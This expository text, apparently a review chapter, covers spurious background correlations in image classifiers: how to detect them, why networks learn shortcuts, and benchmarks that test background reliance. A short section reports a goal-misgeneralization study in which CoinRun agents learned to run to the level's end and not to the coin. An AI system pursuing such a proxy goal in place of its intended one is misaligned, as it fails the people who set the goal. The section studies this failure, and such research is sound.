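A high score is more informative than a low one. A trained network may be worse than the best possible classifier, so its score gives an upper limit on the overlap, apart from sampling error. A balanced accuracy of 99 per cent means the overlap is at most about 0.02. A score of 55 per cent could mean that the classes share their backgrounds, or that the network failed to learn how the backgrounds differ.

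The overlap is also an average, so it can be moderate even when some backgrounds belong to only one class. The classifier's probabilities for individual images can identify these backgrounds, since values near 0 or 1 mark backgrounds that belong almost entirely to one class. In causal inference, the propensity score (the probability of an action given the confounding variables) has the same use. Images for which the classifier is confident and wrong are good candidates for conflicting images, and a developer can find them without first naming the setting.

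The test score depends on how the developer splits the images. If frames from one camera are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can recognise the place. If the score is no longer high when the two sets come from different locations, the label is tied to particular places. If the score stays high, the association carries over to new places.

The background classifier can also show that the list of settings is incomplete. In Waterbirds, the two listed backgrounds predict the label with 95 per cent accuracy. If a classifier trained on images with the birds covered reached 99 per cent, either the backgrounds would contain another cue or the covered images would still contain information about the birds.

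### Finding settings that nobody listed

Several recent programs compile the list of settings automatically. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to caption each image and a language model to extract objects, descriptions and settings from the captions. It then clusters the extracted terms to merge synonyms such as "tv" and "television". The resulting table lists each image's attributes, so a developer can count how often each attribute appears with each label, just as they would with settings annotated by a person.

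Parent and colleagues use the table to audit models that retrieve images in response to a text query. They compare how often each attribute occurs among the highest-ranked images and in the whole set. Their main result is an average AUROC of 0.93 with 16 attributes. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Here it measures how well the attributes predict which images the model will rank in its top 5 per cent, not the share of spurious correlations that the method finds. For pictures of jewellery, the score rose from 0.56 with two attributes to 0.93 with 16.

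Their test on Waterbirds is similarly limited. The method extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the test images without using any labels, and a developer needs background terms like these to build the table. But bird and background are uncorrelated in the test set, so the test shows that the method can name the backgrounds but doesn't show whether it can detect their correlation with the birds.

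Captions contain errors, and Parent and colleagues prove that some errors are harmless to the direction of an association. If the captioning model mentions an attribute in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that do not, then

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

Suppose grass appears in 90 per cent of cow pictures and 10 per cent of other pictures. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.05, the difference shrinks from 80 percentage points to 60 but keeps its sign.

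The proof requires the same error rates in both groups, which may not hold when object and setting usually occur together. Suppose half the pictures in each class show water, but the captioning model mentions it for 90 per cent of the waterbirds on water and 60 per cent of the landbirds on water. The captions would then mention water for 45 per cent of waterbirds and 30 per cent of landbirds, although the true shares are equal. Missing combinations are even easier to overlook. If all 1,000 cows stand on grass and the captions omit the grass in a fifth of the pictures, the table will show 200 cows away from grass in a cell that should be empty.

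Other image programs differ mainly in how they find the attributes. *BiasEdit* (2026) extracts keywords from each image with a vision-language model, then uses a statistical test to select suspicious ones for each class. *ConceptScope* (2025) doesn't use captions. It applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to the representations of CLIP, a widely used model of images and text. It sorts the resulting concepts into target, context and bias, and it found previously unreported biases in ImageNet. However, it depends on what CLIP represents, and its concept predictions were less accurate for specialised collections of facial emotions and textures.

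*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) reports that in most of 11 datasets, more than half the images contained at least one spurious attribute identified by the paper's program. This suggests that such attributes are common, but not that any combinations of label and attribute are missing. For example, grass could appear in every picture of every animal and so have no association with any label.

The most careful statistical procedure, in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), was developed for text. Ravuru and Srivastava give a language model training examples without their labels and ask it to propose surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so anyone can rerun the count. For every pattern and label, they build a two-by-two table and apply Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely an association at least that strong would be if the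 two were independent. They correct for the number of tests and keep only associations that appear again in a separate part of the data. Repeating the test on separate data is also useful for small image classes, because a coincidence in one part of the data is unlikely to recur in another.

One pattern Ravuru and Srivastava discuss is the word "never" in a collection of sentence pairs, where it is associated with the "contradiction" label with an odds ratio of 2.86. The odds ratio for Waterbirds is (3,498 × 1,057) / (184 × 56), or about 359. However, an association in the data does not mean that a model uses it. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited ten patterns out of the text, they found that one language model's predictions depended on nine of them and another's on six. On a collection of online comments, groups based on their patterns gave the same worst-group accuracy, 70.1 per cent, as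 groups annotated by hand.

One of their filters discards patterns that occur in nearly all examples of a label, on the grounds that they are probably part of the label's definition. If every cow stands on grass, this filter removes grass from the list and hides the problem. The filter is optional, so a developer looking for attributes that always occur with a label should leave it out and have a person judge which of the remaining attributes define the label.

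Estimating each attribute's effect on the label would not fully automate that judgement. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) does this for attributes that are already annotated, and gives conditions under which the effect is identifiable, for example when the label depends only on the image and images with a changed attribute are also available. But the paper warns that the estimates become error-prone when the correlation is high, and an empty cell leaves no data to estimate from.

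Captions also leave out anything the captioning model does not detect or cannot name, such as sensor noise, compression artefacts or a faint border from one brand of camera. A background classifier may detect these, but the developer then has to work out what it detected. A good way to start is to sort the images by the classifier's score and look at the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

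## Which variable a network learns when the data do not decide

If the animal and the background never conflict in a set of cow images, every rule that fits the labels has the same likelihood. A network trained on those images still returns an answer for a cow on a beach, and that answer depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the initial weights and any earlier training on other images. A model with two weights is enough to show how.

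Let O be 1 if a picture shows a cow and −1 if not, and let S be B if it shows grass and −B if not. The score is a × O + b × S, and a positive score means "cow". The target score is 1 for cows on grass and −1 for pictures with neither. Any weights with a + bB = 1 fit these targets perfectly. The table shows the weights reached by training on the squared error, and how they classify a cow on a beach.

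| Strength of grass, B | Optimiser | Initial a and b | Final a and b | Score of a cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient descent | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Gradient descent | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | Equal-sized steps for both weights | 0 and 0 | 0.33 and 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | Gradient descent | 0.6 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Gradient descent | 0 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.6 |

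Doubling B changes only the units used to record grass, but it turns an undecided score into a wrong one. The architecture of a deep network has a similar influence, because the early layers determine how strongly each feature reaches the later ones. Pretraining changes the starting point. A network that has learned to recognise animals in many settings might start like the fourth row, and one that has learned to recognise landscapes might start like the fifth.

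### Simplicity bias

Real networks choose among far more rules than this. A common explanation for their choice is simplicity bias, a tendency of standard training to find simple rules first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* with images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. In all 50,000 training images, the digit 0 appeared with a car in one class and the digit 1 with a truck in the other.

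Four standard image networks reached 100 per cent accuracy. When Shah and colleagues randomly swapped the digits between test images, accuracy fell to chance. When they swapped the photographs instead, the predictions stayed the same and the underlying scores barely changed. One of the four networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs also contained information about the label.

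If a network can get only 95.4 per cent from the photographs but 100 per cent from the digits, it may learn the digits because they predict the label better, rather than because they are simpler. To separate these explanations, Shah and colleagues ran a second experiment using generated lists of numbers. One number in each list predicted the label 95 per cent of the time with a single threshold. Each of the others predicted it perfectly, but needed six thresholds to divide its values into seven alternating bands. Small networks trained on these lists did not use the perfect cues and scored 94 to 95 per cent on test data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help, but the same networks reached 100 per cent once the simple number was removed.

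Simplicity bias can therefore outweigh evidence in the data, at least in an artificial case. How far this applies to cows and grass depends on whether the grass is simpler than the cow. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are simpler in general. They measure simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in an accurate decision boundary, which is easy to count for numerical data arranged in bands but not for photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined simplicity rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, if one group of images is harder for the model than another.

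### Geometric skew

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also use the setting when the object is just as easy to learn and more reliable. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the cause using deliberately easy tasks. These tasks include some conflicting images, but a linear rule based on the object predicts the label perfectly, the setting has only two values, and object and setting are independent within each class.

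The analysis starts with the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule that classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least 1 and has the smallest possible weights. This classifier uses the background if some cows are harder to recognise than others. If every cow is equally recognisable, it does not, however rare the images are in which the background conflicts with the label.

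Suppose the object score is 1 for a clear cow and 0.2 for a faint one, the setting is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and camels mirror the cows. The many cows on grass include faint ones, but the few cows on sand happen all to be clear. A rule that uses only the object needs a weight of 5 to give the faint cows a margin of 1. Using the setting as well is much cheaper:

0.2a + b = 1 (faint cow on grass)
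a − b = 1 (clear cow on sand)

The solution is a = 1.67 and b = 0.67, whose combined length is 1.8 instead of 5. This rule fits all the training data, but it gives a faint cow on sand a score of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and so classifies it as a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in cost a geometric skew. Let r be the length of the weights needed to classify only the conflicting images by the object, divided by the length needed to classify all images that way. With the setting coded as 1 or −1, they prove that its weight b satisfies

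1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1.

As conflicting images become very rare, r approaches 0 and the lower bound on b approaches 1. When they are as varied as the other images, r approaches 1 and the upper bound falls to 0. In between, the bounds can be loose. In the example, r is 0.2, so b could be anywhere from 0.11 to 4.

The argument holds only if r shrinks as conflicting images become rarer. Nagarajan and colleagues observed in handwritten digits and small photographs that the required weights grow with the number of training examples, but they did not prove why. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples. If so, a developer who collects conflicting images should include difficult ones, because a network trained with only a few typical cows on beaches can still rely on the background.

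### Statistical skew

Even if every cow is equally clear, a network trained by gradient descent can rely on the setting for a long time. At the first step, all examples have about the same influence. If a share p of the images has the usual setting, the update to the setting weight is 2p − 1 times the update to the object weight. With p = 0.95, it is 90 per cent as large.

Later steps correct this only slowly, because gradients shrink as the model fits the examples better. For two features coded as 1 or −1 and the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the setting's weight settles near ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.47 for p = 0.95. The object's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, so the setting's weight is about 24 per cent of the object's after 1,000 units of time and about 11 per cent after a million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same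 logarithmic pattern for all their easy tasks without a geometric skew, and call this second mechanism a statistical skew.

To isolate it in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with the usual cue and one with the opposite cue. They then duplicated the images with the usual cue until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication changes how often the network trains on an image but not what is needed to fit the set, so it adds no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were less robust when the cue's strength and its correlation with the label changed. This held for a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on small photographs.

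The proofs cover linear classifiers, for which the two skews account for every failure in these easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other mechanisms in deep networks, and one of their experiments shows that a table of counts can miss a correlation that affects the network. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog pictures blue and a minority green, with no correlation between tint and label. When all the test pictures were green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels, which nobody would see by looking at the pictures.

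### A proof for the exclusive-or

The theorems proved in 2020 covered simpler cases than those found in practice. Nagarajan and colleagues proved theorems about linear classifiers, and Shah and colleagues proved one about a small network trained on data in which two cues each predicted the label perfectly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer, trained in the usual way, when the true rule is harder than the shortcut and some examples contradict the shortcut.

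Each example is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ lies between 0 and ½. A smaller λ means a stronger spurious correlation. The remaining d − 3 numbers are noise.

Neither of the first two numbers is correlated with the label on its own, so a network has to combine them to predict the label. The shortcut has a correlation of 1 − 2λ with the label, or 0.8 when λ is 0.1, so the network can use it directly from the first steps of training.

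Training then goes through three stages. In a very short first stage, the sign of each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of the unit's output weight. In the second, the shortcut's weights grow exponentially until the network's predictions follow the third number. The network's dependence on the exclusive-or also grows, but from a much lower level. In the third stage, which takes up most of the training, the network already fits the ordinary examples well, so they contribute little to the gradient and leave almost no signal for learning the exclusive-or.

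If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, the theorem implies that accuracy approaches 100 per cent on ordinary examples and zero on conflicting ones as d grows. This result applies when the network has seen roughly as many examples as it would need to learn the exclusive-or without the shortcut, and does not rule out improvement later in training.

In simulations, the network does improve later when λ is large enough. The shortcut's weights grow until confident errors on the conflicting examples outweigh the gains on the others. The weights then shrink, and some hidden units learn the exclusive-or. The network ends up with separate groups of units for the two rules. It can classify both kinds of example correctly, but it never fully discards the shortcut.

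LaBonte and Muthukumar explain the timing with a single idealised hidden unit. The squared weight on the shortcut settles at g = ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the weight on the true rule then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)g. If the weight on the true rule starts at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.05, as in several of their simulations, their formula gives the following times for the true rule to overtake the shortcut.

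| Share of conflicting examples, λ | Growth rate of the true rule | Steps to overtake the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | about 370 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | about 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | about 11,400 |

These figures are for one idealised unit and are not forecasts for a real network, but the trend is informative. The rarer the conflicting examples, the longer it takes to learn the true rule. This delay grows without limit as λ approaches zero, and with no conflicting examples, longer training cannot help.

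LaBonte and Muthukumar acknowledge other limits of the proof. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, inputs that are lists of 1s and −1s instead of photographs, a single shortcut, and training on fresh examples at every step. It also requires the learning rate to become small as d grows, and experiments from the previous year suggest that this requirement matters.

### Large learning rates

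The learning rate sets the size of each training step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of learning rates. They trained most of the networks until they fitted every training image, then tested all of them on images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. In the Colored MNIST dataset the cue is the colour of a digit, and in Double MNIST it is a second, brighter digit. MNIST-CIFAR extends the stacked pictures of Shah and colleagues to ten classes.

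| Dataset and network | Conflicting training images | Lowest test accuracy | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 2.5% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | 2.5% | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet50 | 2.5% | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet50 | 2.5% | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet18 | 10% | 26.2% | 47.5% |

The two accuracies are the lowest and highest across the learning rates, and accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. Changing this setting, which developers often leave at its default, shifted accuracy by as much as 20 to 50 percentage points. This complicates any claim about what networks "naturally" learn, since the same ResNet50 trained on the same images looks badly biased at one learning rate and nearly unbiased at another.

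Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. A network first learns the cue and so gets the conflicting images wrong. Large steps make its scores grow quickly, and as they grow, the loss on wrong answers keeps rising while the loss on right answers approaches zero. Suppose 2.5 per cent of the images are conflicting, and the network scores the class indicated by the cue higher by the same margin in every image. The conflicting images then account for about 10 per cent of the total loss at a margin of 1, 62 per cent at 3 and 95 per cent at 5. At that point training concentrates on them almost as if they had extra weight.

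Test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the training loss that came from conflicting images, which supports this mechanism. An experiment that changed the share directly would be stronger evidence. The mechanism also depends on conflicting images, so it does not apply when the training data contain none.

Other settings can work as well. On Colored MNIST with a ResNet18, changing only the momentum raised accuracy from 68.4 to 91.2 per cent, and changing only the batch size raised it to 90.3. Barsbey and colleagues argue for large learning rates mainly because these also made networks easier to compress. Tuning the learning rate does not always work, though. Shah and colleagues included it in their search and still found only networks that followed the noisy cue. A developer with some conflicting images should try several learning rates before a more elaborate method, and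 compare the resulting networks on images in which the cue does not predict the label.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Networks trained with identical settings can still learn different rules, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test images, but more than two points on pixelated versions. They found similar differences in medical imaging, where networks that were equally good at detecting eye disease in ordinary tests differed in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from training.

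These results show that picking the seed with the best ordinary test score is close to picking at random. They do not show that some seeds learned objects and others learned settings, because pixelation does not change the background. Training several seeds and comparing them on altered images takes few resources and can reveal how they differ.

Agreement between networks trained from different seeds does not rule out a bias that they all share, because changing the seed reveals only what varies at random. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, all four architectures did not use the photographs, and ensembles of separately trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature.

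### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity arises when a program learns to act rather than classify. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places.

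When the coin was moved, the agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agents had learned something closer to getting to the end. Moving the coin does not show exactly what they had learned, because heading for the final wall and always running right would look much the same. Counting collected coins would also overstate how often the agents pursued the coin, since they can pick it up by accident when it lies on their way to the end.

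Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. The agents missed the coin less often as the share of these levels rose, and a few per cent was enough for a marked improvement. Moving the coin is the counterpart of adding conflicting images, so the result suggests that adding even a small number of those images can help. The share needed probably depends on the task, as it does in the exclusive-or model.

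### Do networks favour backgrounds or objects?

Some interpret these results as showing that training favours features that are easy to learn, as backgrounds often are. Others think this describes small networks trained from scratch, and that networks pretrained on very large collections favour objects. Recent evidence supports the first view within limits. The 2026 proof confirms that a network can learn a shortcut first even when some of the data contradict it, but its setup makes the shortcut simpler. The 2025 experiments, which include ordinary photographs, show that later training can undo much of the early preference. In networks trained on ImageNet from scratch, a larger learning rate reduced the share of the prediction that an attribution method traced to the background.

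These studies offer less evidence for the second view, because most of the networks started from random weights. The exception is a Swin Transformer that Barsbey and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on celebrity faces, where hair colour and sex are correlated. Its accuracy on the worst group ranged from 40.9 to 48.2 per cent, depending on the learning rate, so pretraining on more than a million photographs did not prevent the failure. But ImageNet is small by current standards and has no classes for hair colour or sex, which makes this a weak test of what larger collections can do. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, networks pretrained on about 300 million images were far more accurate on altered pictures than those trained on ImageNet alone, but their accuracy still varied by about two points between seeds when the contrast changed.

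The two views are compatible if "easy" means easy from a given starting point. Pretraining can make a cow's shape as easy to use as the colour of grass, as in the fourth row of the first table, and the same preference for easy features then favours the shape. Whether this happens in a particular model has to be measured. Pretraining is likely to help most with cues that vary in the pretraining images. A large web collection may contain no X-rays, so pretraining on it does more to prevent reliance on grass than on the mark of one hospital's scanner.

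## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on the background

A random test split cannot reveal reliance on the background, because its images pair objects with backgrounds as the training images do. In the Spawrious benchmark of dog pictures, every classifier that Lynch and colleagues trained scored 98 or 99 per cent on pictures with the usual pairings. Some of the same training methods produced scores below 50 per cent on pictures with new pairings.

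Inspecting a classifier's neurons also requires examples in which the object appears without its usual background. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them could represent either property, and only different examples, such as female doctors, can show which. Similarly, in a collection where every cow stands on grass, a neuron that is active for every cow may be detecting the grass.

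A useful test therefore has to change the pairing of object and setting. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a fail shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New locations | The classifier copes with whatever differs between these places | Something about the place matters, though perhaps not the background | New cameras, lighting or species |
| Accuracy by combination | No tested combination is much worse than the others | Accuracy depends on the pairing | Small groups; objects that look different in different settings |
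| Swapped backgrounds | These backgrounds seldom change the answer | A background can override the object | Cut-out edges; mismatched light and scale |
| Removed objects | The background alone seldom produces the label | The background alone can produce the label | Object-shaped holes, shadows, or no "none of these" answer |
| Edits to one image | This edit does not change the answer for this image | Something in the edit changes the answer | Accidental changes to the object |

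### New locations

The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues is a good model for the first test. They chose 20 camera locations at random from one region, the American Southwest, so that the plants and animals would be similar across locations. They kept ten locations out of training, nine for testing and one for validation. At the other ten, they used pictures from odd days for testing and pictures from even days for training and further validation. They alternated days because splitting at a single date would have put different seasons, with different vegetation and species, in the two sets.

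"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trains an Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on 13,553 pictures and tests it on 15,827 pictures from the same locations and 23,275 from nine others. Because a camera takes up to five frames each time it is triggered, the paper also scores whole sequences by their most confident prediction. The table gives the top-1 error, the share of cases in which the network's top prediction is wrong.

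| Input | Seen locations | Unseen locations | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |
| Full images, whole sequence | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.8 | 95% |
| Cropped animals, whole sequence | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.7 | 123% |

Cropping removes most of the scenery and enlarges the animal, which helps at every location. The error falls by 57 per cent at seen locations and by 52 per cent at unseen ones. This halves the gap in percentage points, but the ratio of unseen to seen error rises slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4. If scenery outside the crop were the only cause of the gap, cropping would have closed it.

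The odds of an error are 3.0 times as high at unseen locations as at seen ones for full images, and 2.7 times as high for crops. The gap is slightly smaller for crops by this measure, so the results do not establish that cropping makes the network more dependent on location. Because the choice of measure matters whenever two classifiers have very different error rates, a developer should report the error rates at both seen and unseen locations instead of a single gap.

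A rectangular crop still contains some background, and a new location changes more than the background. The cameras differ in type, angle and distance from the animals, and some use infrared while others use a white flash. Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. In one of their examples, the network classified a cropped image of a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. That error may have been unrelated to the background.

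Beery and colleagues estimated that a species needed about 500 training examples to reach a given error rate at seen locations and 10,000 to reach the same rate at unseen ones. The estimate comes from straight lines fitted to widely scattered points, so the factor of 20 is rough.

A classifier can pass a test on new locations while still relying on the background. If cows stand on grass at those locations too, a classifier that only detects grass does well at all of them. Listing the error for each location separately also helps, since pictures from one camera are not independent.

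In medicine, the new location is usually another hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone therefore gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the two collections combined. A network trained on both reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Networks also correctly identified which of the two sources an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

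The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 could have come from different patients or equipment in Indiana. Zech and colleagues therefore resampled the training images to change the rate of pneumonia in each hospital's images. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. But when one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the internal score rose and the network did significantly worse in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the original gap because it shows that the association between hospital and disease caused part of the failure.

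### Accuracy by combination

If a developer knows the background of each test image, they can calculate accuracy separately for every combination of label and background. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, a 2022 paper, reports CLIP's accuracy on all four combinations in Waterbirds.

| Label | Water background | Land background |
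|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The worst-group accuracy is 70.1 per cent. If the test images had the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, the overall accuracy would be 96 per cent, and images of waterbirds on land would barely affect it.

CLIP answers "waterbird" more often when the background changes from land to water. The rate rises from 70.1 to 88.3 per cent for waterbirds and from 0.9 to 9.5 per cent for landbirds, as expected from a classifier that uses water as evidence of a waterbird. This helps to explain its low accuracy on waterbirds shown on land. Land backgrounds do not simply make birds harder to see, because CLIP classifies landbirds more accurately on land than on water.

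Other versions of CLIP give different results. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 72.9 per cent for a version built on ResNet50 and 83.6 per cent for the larger ViT-L/14.

Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small, because a group can score lowest by chance. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90 per cent in each of ten groups, and each group has 20 test images. The lowest of the ten measured accuracies would average about 79 per cent. A developer should therefore report the number of images in each group and test the worst group again on new images.

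Spawrious, which has four dog breeds and six backgrounds, applies this kind of test to combinations of breed and background that are missing from training. In the one-to-one version, most training pictures of each breed show that breed's own background, and a small share show a background common to all four breeds. The test pictures show each breed against a background it never appeared with in training.

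In the many-to-many version, pairs of breeds go with pairs of backgrounds. In the training pictures of the split labelled "hard", bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The test pictures swap the backgrounds between the two pairs. Because the pairs share no background in training, the training pictures cannot rule out a classifier that uses the background to choose a pair of breeds and then uses the dog to choose within the pair. The training pictures in the one-to-one version can rule this out, because all four breeds share a background.

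Lynch and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on these splits. The table gives their accuracy after standard training. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

| Split | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2% | 77.5% |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5% | 83.8% |
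| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0% | 58.7% |

Lynch and colleagues assigned the difficulty labels according to how well a standard classifier did, with no theoretical basis. For ResNet50, the many-to-many "medium" split was harder than the "hard" one. None of the six training methods they compared reached 70 per cent accuracy on either split.

Which wrong labels a classifier chooses can reveal more about its reliance on the background than how many errors it makes. In the one-to-one hard split, the test dachshunds stand in snow, which was the usual background for labradors in training. The most common mistake was to call these dachshunds labradors. If the pictures were merely difficult, there would be no particular reason to expect that mistake.

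### Swapped backgrounds

Pasting the same objects onto different backgrounds ensures that no group contains harder objects than another. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures per class. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a class chosen at random.

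The same-class version controls for damage from cutting and pasting. Xiao and colleagues measured background reliance by comparing the two pasted versions with each other, not with the original photographs. The table gives their results for one architecture, ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet or only on the nine classes.

| Training data | Original picture | Same-class background | Random-class background | Gap between the pasted versions |
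|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The first network's accuracy is 19.9 points lower on random-class backgrounds than on the original images. It loses 13.9 points even when the new background comes from the same class, which leaves 6.0 points for the change in the background's class. This may underestimate the effect of that change, because the classes are so broad that a penguin placed in a parrot's tree counts as having a same-class background, and about one in nine random-class backgrounds comes from the object's own class.

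Across architectures, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

For 87.5 per cent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class. This is a worst-case figure because they tried many backgrounds for each object, and trying more could only raise it. They also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of the pictures correctly. But they counted pictures that the network recognised in the original and got wrong when a random-class background was pasted in, so the figure includes failures that the pasting caused.

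Newer models do better on the same pictures. The best network Xiao and colleagues tested scored 78.0 per cent on random-class backgrounds, while Rubinstein and colleagues report 91.9 per cent for CLIP ViT-L/14.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) graded how far each background was from matching an object, rather than using only matching and mismatched backgrounds. They combined 1,137 backgrounds with cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes. For each background, they ranked the object classes by their distance from the class of the original object. They measured distance by comparing classifiers' last-layer weights for each class, which are similar for classes that look alike, and averaged the result over ten classifiers.

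All 35 models tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew, with a total fall of about 9 to 19 percentage points. The fall remained after controlling for the size and position of the object and for the particular object and background. It also remained in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures after controlling for visible discontinuities at the edges of the cut-outs.

The scale may be circular, because classifiers define the distances that then predict classifiers' errors. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy with distances from networks that had learned their features without labels, although they still used ImageNet labels to derive the distances. Distances based on WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, gave a differently shaped curve. The result therefore concerns how alike two classes look to image classifiers, which may differ from how strange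 a combination seems to a person. Accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings.

### Removed objects

Showing a classifier a picture of an empty meadow tests whether grass alone can produce the label "cow". Xiao and colleagues removed objects from pictures by covering each object's bounding box with repeated strips of the surrounding background. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes still named the missing object's class in 43.6 per cent of these pictures, and the one trained on all of ImageNet did so in 17.8 per cent. Random guessing among the nine classes would be correct 11.1 per cent of the time.

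Bersch and colleagues tested six representative models on background-only pictures. On average, the models correctly identified the missing object in 13.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 possible classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object, roughly nine times as many as chance would produce.

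Scores on backgrounds alone show that the models have learned what usually appears in a setting. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks scored higher on this test, but also classified images with misleading backgrounds more accurately when the object was present. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list cannot report that the object is missing. The test is fairer if "no cow" is a possible answer, because answering "cow" for an empty meadow is then wrong.

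How the object is removed can decide the result. A plain rectangle hides the object's outline, but a large black one is unlike anything in the training data. Filling the hole with a generative model looks more natural, but Xiao and colleagues avoided generative filling because the model might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues did use it, but had a person inspect every picture because automatic filling had often left parts of the object behind or produced implausible structures.

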